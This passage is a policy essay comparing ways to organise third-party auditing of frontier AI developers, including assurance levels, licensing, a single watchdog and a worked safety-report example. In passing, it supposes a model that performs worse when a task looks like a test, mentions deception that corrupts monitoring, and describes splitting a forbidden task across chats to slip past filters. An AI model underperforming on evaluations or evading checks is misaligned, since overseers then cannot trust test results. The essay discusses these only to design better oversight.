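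The alternative closest to ISSA 5000 is to admit any firm that meets set conditions, as Illinois loosely does. Its supporters include AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill and has run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. The British government also wants a market of third-party providers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from its technology department, DSIT, lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's main challenges. This design lets labs, certifiers and audit firms all compete, and lawmakers can tighten the conditions as the field matures, but the conditions have little effect unless someone checks that firms meet them.

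The June draft in Congress would add that check by creating licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). The theory comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which argues that ordinary regulation of AI has two problems: officials struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements, and leaving the job to industry hands public decisions about values to private companies. It proposes that the government set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers. Competition could produce better tests, or cheaper and gentler ones, so the design's success depends on how well the licensing authority can tell the difference.

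Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a single body instead. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes that the US create one modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the securities regulator's oversight (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Developers would at first share new models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and private auditors could help.

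The idea quickly won support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among others (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*), and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Developers can't shop around if there is only one tester, and a well-funded tester could afford the salaries and computing. But most of the money would come from the companies under test, and the early tests would be written in consultation with them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that no institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). They would give the testing to organisations with a record of serving the public interest, such as a pairing of RAND's national security researchers with a civil liberties group. Any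 blind spot in a single tester's methods would also apply to every model in the country.

Government testers could do the most sensitive work under any of these designs. Some tests require classified knowledge about weapons, and a public institute doesn't lose a client by reporting bad news. Hassabis would involve the US national laboratories for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues think the most demanding audits will probably need government involvement. The drawbacks are politics and government pay, which makes it hard to compete with developers for staff.

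### An audit of the company, at four levels

The fullest plan for combining different kinds of firm is *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By this definition, a lab that tests only the public version of a chatbot is not conducting an audit, however good its tests are.

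They want auditors to look at the company as a whole, because a finding can be true of one system but misleading about the rest, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor might show that a developer's best-known chatbot has strong filters while staff use an unfiltered version with access to far more of the company's computers. Or the company might connect a model to a new tool a few days after the auditor tested it. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as when a hacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests across several chats.

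The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an audit can rule out. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What could still go unnoticed | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
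| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited evaluation organisations under a lead auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer |
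| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Lead auditors and many specialists, probably with government involvement |

"Limited" may mean less here than an accountant would expect, since Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. The important step comes at AAL-2, where the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests instead of reading about them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

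The paper does not restrict auditing to one profession, and lists evaluation companies and nonprofits, law firms, accounting firms, security testers and government bodies as possible auditors. If no single organisation has all the skills, a lead auditor should coordinate the others and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. A lead auditor could end up lending only its name while a subcontractor does all the work. The paper suggests requiring a personal signature as a partial defence, because signatures have improved results in financial auditing. Former employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task if a long cooling-off period would leave too few experts.

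The same plan is meant to add auditors quickly without lowering the standard. It proposes tiered accreditation and would let people without accreditation do limited technical work, so that they can learn on real audits. The paper describes training university researchers as auditors as particularly promising, since they already have many of the technical skills. To check whether quality was slipping, figures would be published at least every quarter on capacity and on how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The figures on agreement would be more informative than anything sustainability researchers have had, because those researchers usually see only the published reports.

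It is less certain that accreditation can keep up with new models. An examination written this year may test methods that no longer work on next year's models, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that standards can take years to update while capabilities change within months. But current practice has problems too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

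### What happens after a failed test

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, asks what a developer must do when an outsider finds a problem. In September 2026, she and two colleagues published a post on what makes third-party assessment effective, which the Center says covers eight factors. She told Rubio-Licht at the time that outside testing needs standards of measurement, channels for telling the outsiders concerned about failed checks, a duty to fix failings, and a clear allocation of responsibilities.

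The table applies those four needs to the five designs. The verdicts are judgements, with Illinois as the example of open entry and the June draft bill as the example of licensing.

| Design | Standards of measurement | Bad news reaches outsiders | Duty to fix | Clear responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firms only | No: accountants have none for model behaviour | Only if the law requires publication | Only if the law adds one | Yes: one firm signs |
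| Any firm that meets conditions | No: the auditor must find its own | Yes, in a redacted report | Partly: the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework | Partly: one firm signs, but nobody supervises it |
| Licensed IVOs | Partly: each IVO proposes its own and the government approves them | To the government, not the public | Partly: the IVO recommends fixes and judges the response | Yes, with weak liability |
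| Single body | Yes: this is its main task | Unsettled | Yes, once passing becomes compulsory | Yes for tests of models; unsettled for the company's procedures |
| Government testers | Yes, though perhaps secret ones | To ministers, seldom to the public | Only with a power to block release | Yes, within their own area |

Almost none of this depends on the assessor's profession. Neither an accountant nor a machine-learning researcher can make a developer repair a model unless a law or contract gives them that power. A legislature that addressed only who may sign assurance reports would leave out the parts Bogen considers necessary.

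The assessor's profession matters more for another warning in the Center's September work, that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). An assessor who can judge a weapons test may know nothing about discrimination in lending. If lawmakers widen assurance to cover such harms, they will need expertise that neither today's evaluation labs nor the big audit firms have much of, and a closed list of providers would be awkward to extend. The Center also warned of "regulatory moats", rules so expensive to satisfy that they protect the largest companies from competition.

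### The arguments over open entry

Supporters of open entry say that it brings in scarce expertise. Audit firms can also get that expertise by hiring experts or paying labs as subcontractors, and letting labs sign assurance reports doesn't increase the number of experts. But the firm that signs also decides what to test and when the evidence is enough. If labs could work only as subcontractors, those decisions would fall to people less able to make them. Open entry may not attract new firms, however. The EU opened its platform audits to any qualified firm, and the platforms mostly hired the Big Four.

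The most serious objection is that developers will shop for a lenient assessor. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards invite this, while rigid ones turn audits into box-ticking. A more varied market probably makes shopping easier, because a board can't readily compare an accountant's opinion with a lab's report and may not notice that one involved half as much work as the other. But the problem comes from developers' freedom to choose their assessor, so it would also exist in a market made up entirely of accountants. X, for example, replaced a consultancy that had criticised it with an accounting firm that gave no conclusion on the most sensitive questions.

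The remedy is to limit developers' choice of assessor while keeping the work open to evaluation labs, technical firms and audit firms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that companies now select the vendors that provide their third-party assessments, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms and, at higher levels of assurance, payment from someone other than the developer.

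Developers can put pressure on assessors through access as well as money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a harsh critique of the evaluators' own independence standard, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard can't deal with an assessor's hope of being invited back. That hope most affects organisations that need access to survive. Redwood Research is less exposed if, as a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* claims, losing its official relationships with developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A legal right of access would give other evaluation labs some of the same freedom.

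Audit firms are expected to bring discipline, but critics say they will judge only the paperwork. Evidence from Europe supports both views, since accounting firms there followed a common method and then declined to give assurance on the platforms' algorithms. Better instructions could correct some of this reliance on paperwork. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes a design requirement that assessors examine outcomes as well as process, and an AAL-2 auditor has to rerun some tests. An audit firm bound by either rule couldn't stop at the documents. Records are still the relevant evidence for some claims, such as a developer's claim that it finished every required test before release.

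Evaluation labs have a weakness too, which is that they get extensive access to developers but produce little that a reader can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses this problem now that major developers have promised to give outsiders access. A lab can spend months inside a company and publish a long report of measurements without stating whether the company's claim was true.

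Finally, sceptics doubt that sustainability assurance is a useful guide for AI, because AI has no agreed criteria. A litre of diesel gives off about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide regardless of who calculates it, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how much help with a virus is too much for an AI model to give. Brundage and colleagues accept that no set of criteria is both detailed enough and generally accepted. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It says the blueprint presents obligations, including third-party audits, as a list, although they form a sequence with prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state.

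This is the strongest of the four arguments, but it bears more on what anyone can conclude than on who may conclude it, since accountants need criteria as much as labs do. Companies were also buying assurance on sustainability reports about twenty years before ISSA 5000 existed, often against criteria they had chosen themselves. For such a period, the US government's *Independent Evaluations*, published by NTIA, recommends disclosing the scope and method of each audit so that readers can compare audits. Assurance providers can then draw narrow conclusions, such as whether a developer ran its tests properly and reported the results accurately, but cannot yet conclude that the model is "safe". The danger in the meantime is that an auditor will measure a developer against the developer's own definitions, as Facebook's auditor did when it used the company's definition of "timely".

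### One safety report, three ways to sign it

Suppose a developer wants assurance on a short safety report about a new model. The report makes four claims:

- In a trial, amateurs who used the model got no further towards a biological weapon than amateurs who used a search engine.
- Expert testers needed at least 40 hours to get past the filters against hacking.
- The company ran every test in its safety policy before release.
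- Only forty named employees can copy the model's weights.

Suppose also that the report has three faults that the managers don't know about. The biology trial used a version of the model from three weeks before release, which the company then trained further. The model did badly in the trial partly because it performs worse when a task looks like a test. The list of forty covers the main storage system but not a backup, which six contractors can access.

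In one arrangement, an audit firm leads and hires an evaluation lab as its expert. The firm agrees a scope with the lab, receives its findings and signs one report, perhaps with reasonable assurance on the records and access controls and limited assurance on the two technical claims. The firm would probably find the backup, because auditors routinely ask what is missing from a list. It also has a good chance of finding the wrong version, since it holds both the lab's report and the release log. But it could miss the problem with the suspicious model, because an audit partner might not know that it mattered if the lab overlooked it or mentioned it only in a technical aside. Under rules like those in ISSA 5000, the firm would also have to leave the lab's name out of its report unless the law required otherwise. Readers of a safety report have good reason to want that name, so a legislature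 could require it while keeping the firm fully responsible for the report.

If the evaluation lab leads, with accountants as its experts, the technical testing is stronger but the checks on records may be weaker. The lab can rerun part of the biology trial and look for signs that the model was holding back. But it also writes the accountants' instructions. If it asks them to check the forty names against the main system's logs, they may check only those logs and correctly report that the names match. A good accountant would ask about other copies of the weights, but the lab decides whether to pay her to check them. The lab would also sign for all the work, so it would need to keep complete files and have an outsider review its main judgements, which labs don't yet do reliably.

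The developer could instead buy two separate conclusions. The accountants find the backup and correctly confirm that a biology trial took place before release. The lab addresses the possibility that the model recognized it was being tested, carefully reruns the trial, and confirms that the version it received did not help amateurs, which may also be true. But nobody has tested the product that customers are using, and neither firm has agreed to check that it is the same version the lab received.

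| Arrangement | Who is responsible | What the reader learns | Where an error could pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm leads, lab as expert | The audit firm, for all four claims | One conclusion with a stated level of assurance on each claim; little about how the tests worked | In technical findings that the firm can't question |
| Lab leads, accountants as experts | The lab, for all four claims | One conclusion, with a fuller account of the tests and their limits | In records and systems that the lab didn't think to include |
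| Two signed conclusions | Each firm for its own part; nobody for the whole | Who judged what; the reader must fit the two together | Between the two scopes, as with the version of the model |

The gap between the two firms' conclusions is the easiest of these problems to fix. Each firm could identify the exact version it examined, and one could sign a short statement that the tests, records and released product match. EU law already requires a similar statement from a company's financial auditor when another firm assures the sustainability report.

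The other two gaps depend on who leads the engagement. ISSA 5000 requires the leader to know enough to question the experts and recognise a poor answer, and the same test would work here. An audit firm could reasonably lead an engagement that is mostly about whether a developer followed its own framework, provided its leader could meet that test when dealing with the evaluators. For a report that depends on what the model can do, the leader should probably come from an evaluation lab. Few people in either kind of firm could pass the test for all four claims today, so the most realistic choice for the first few years is two conclusions and a signed statement that they fit together.
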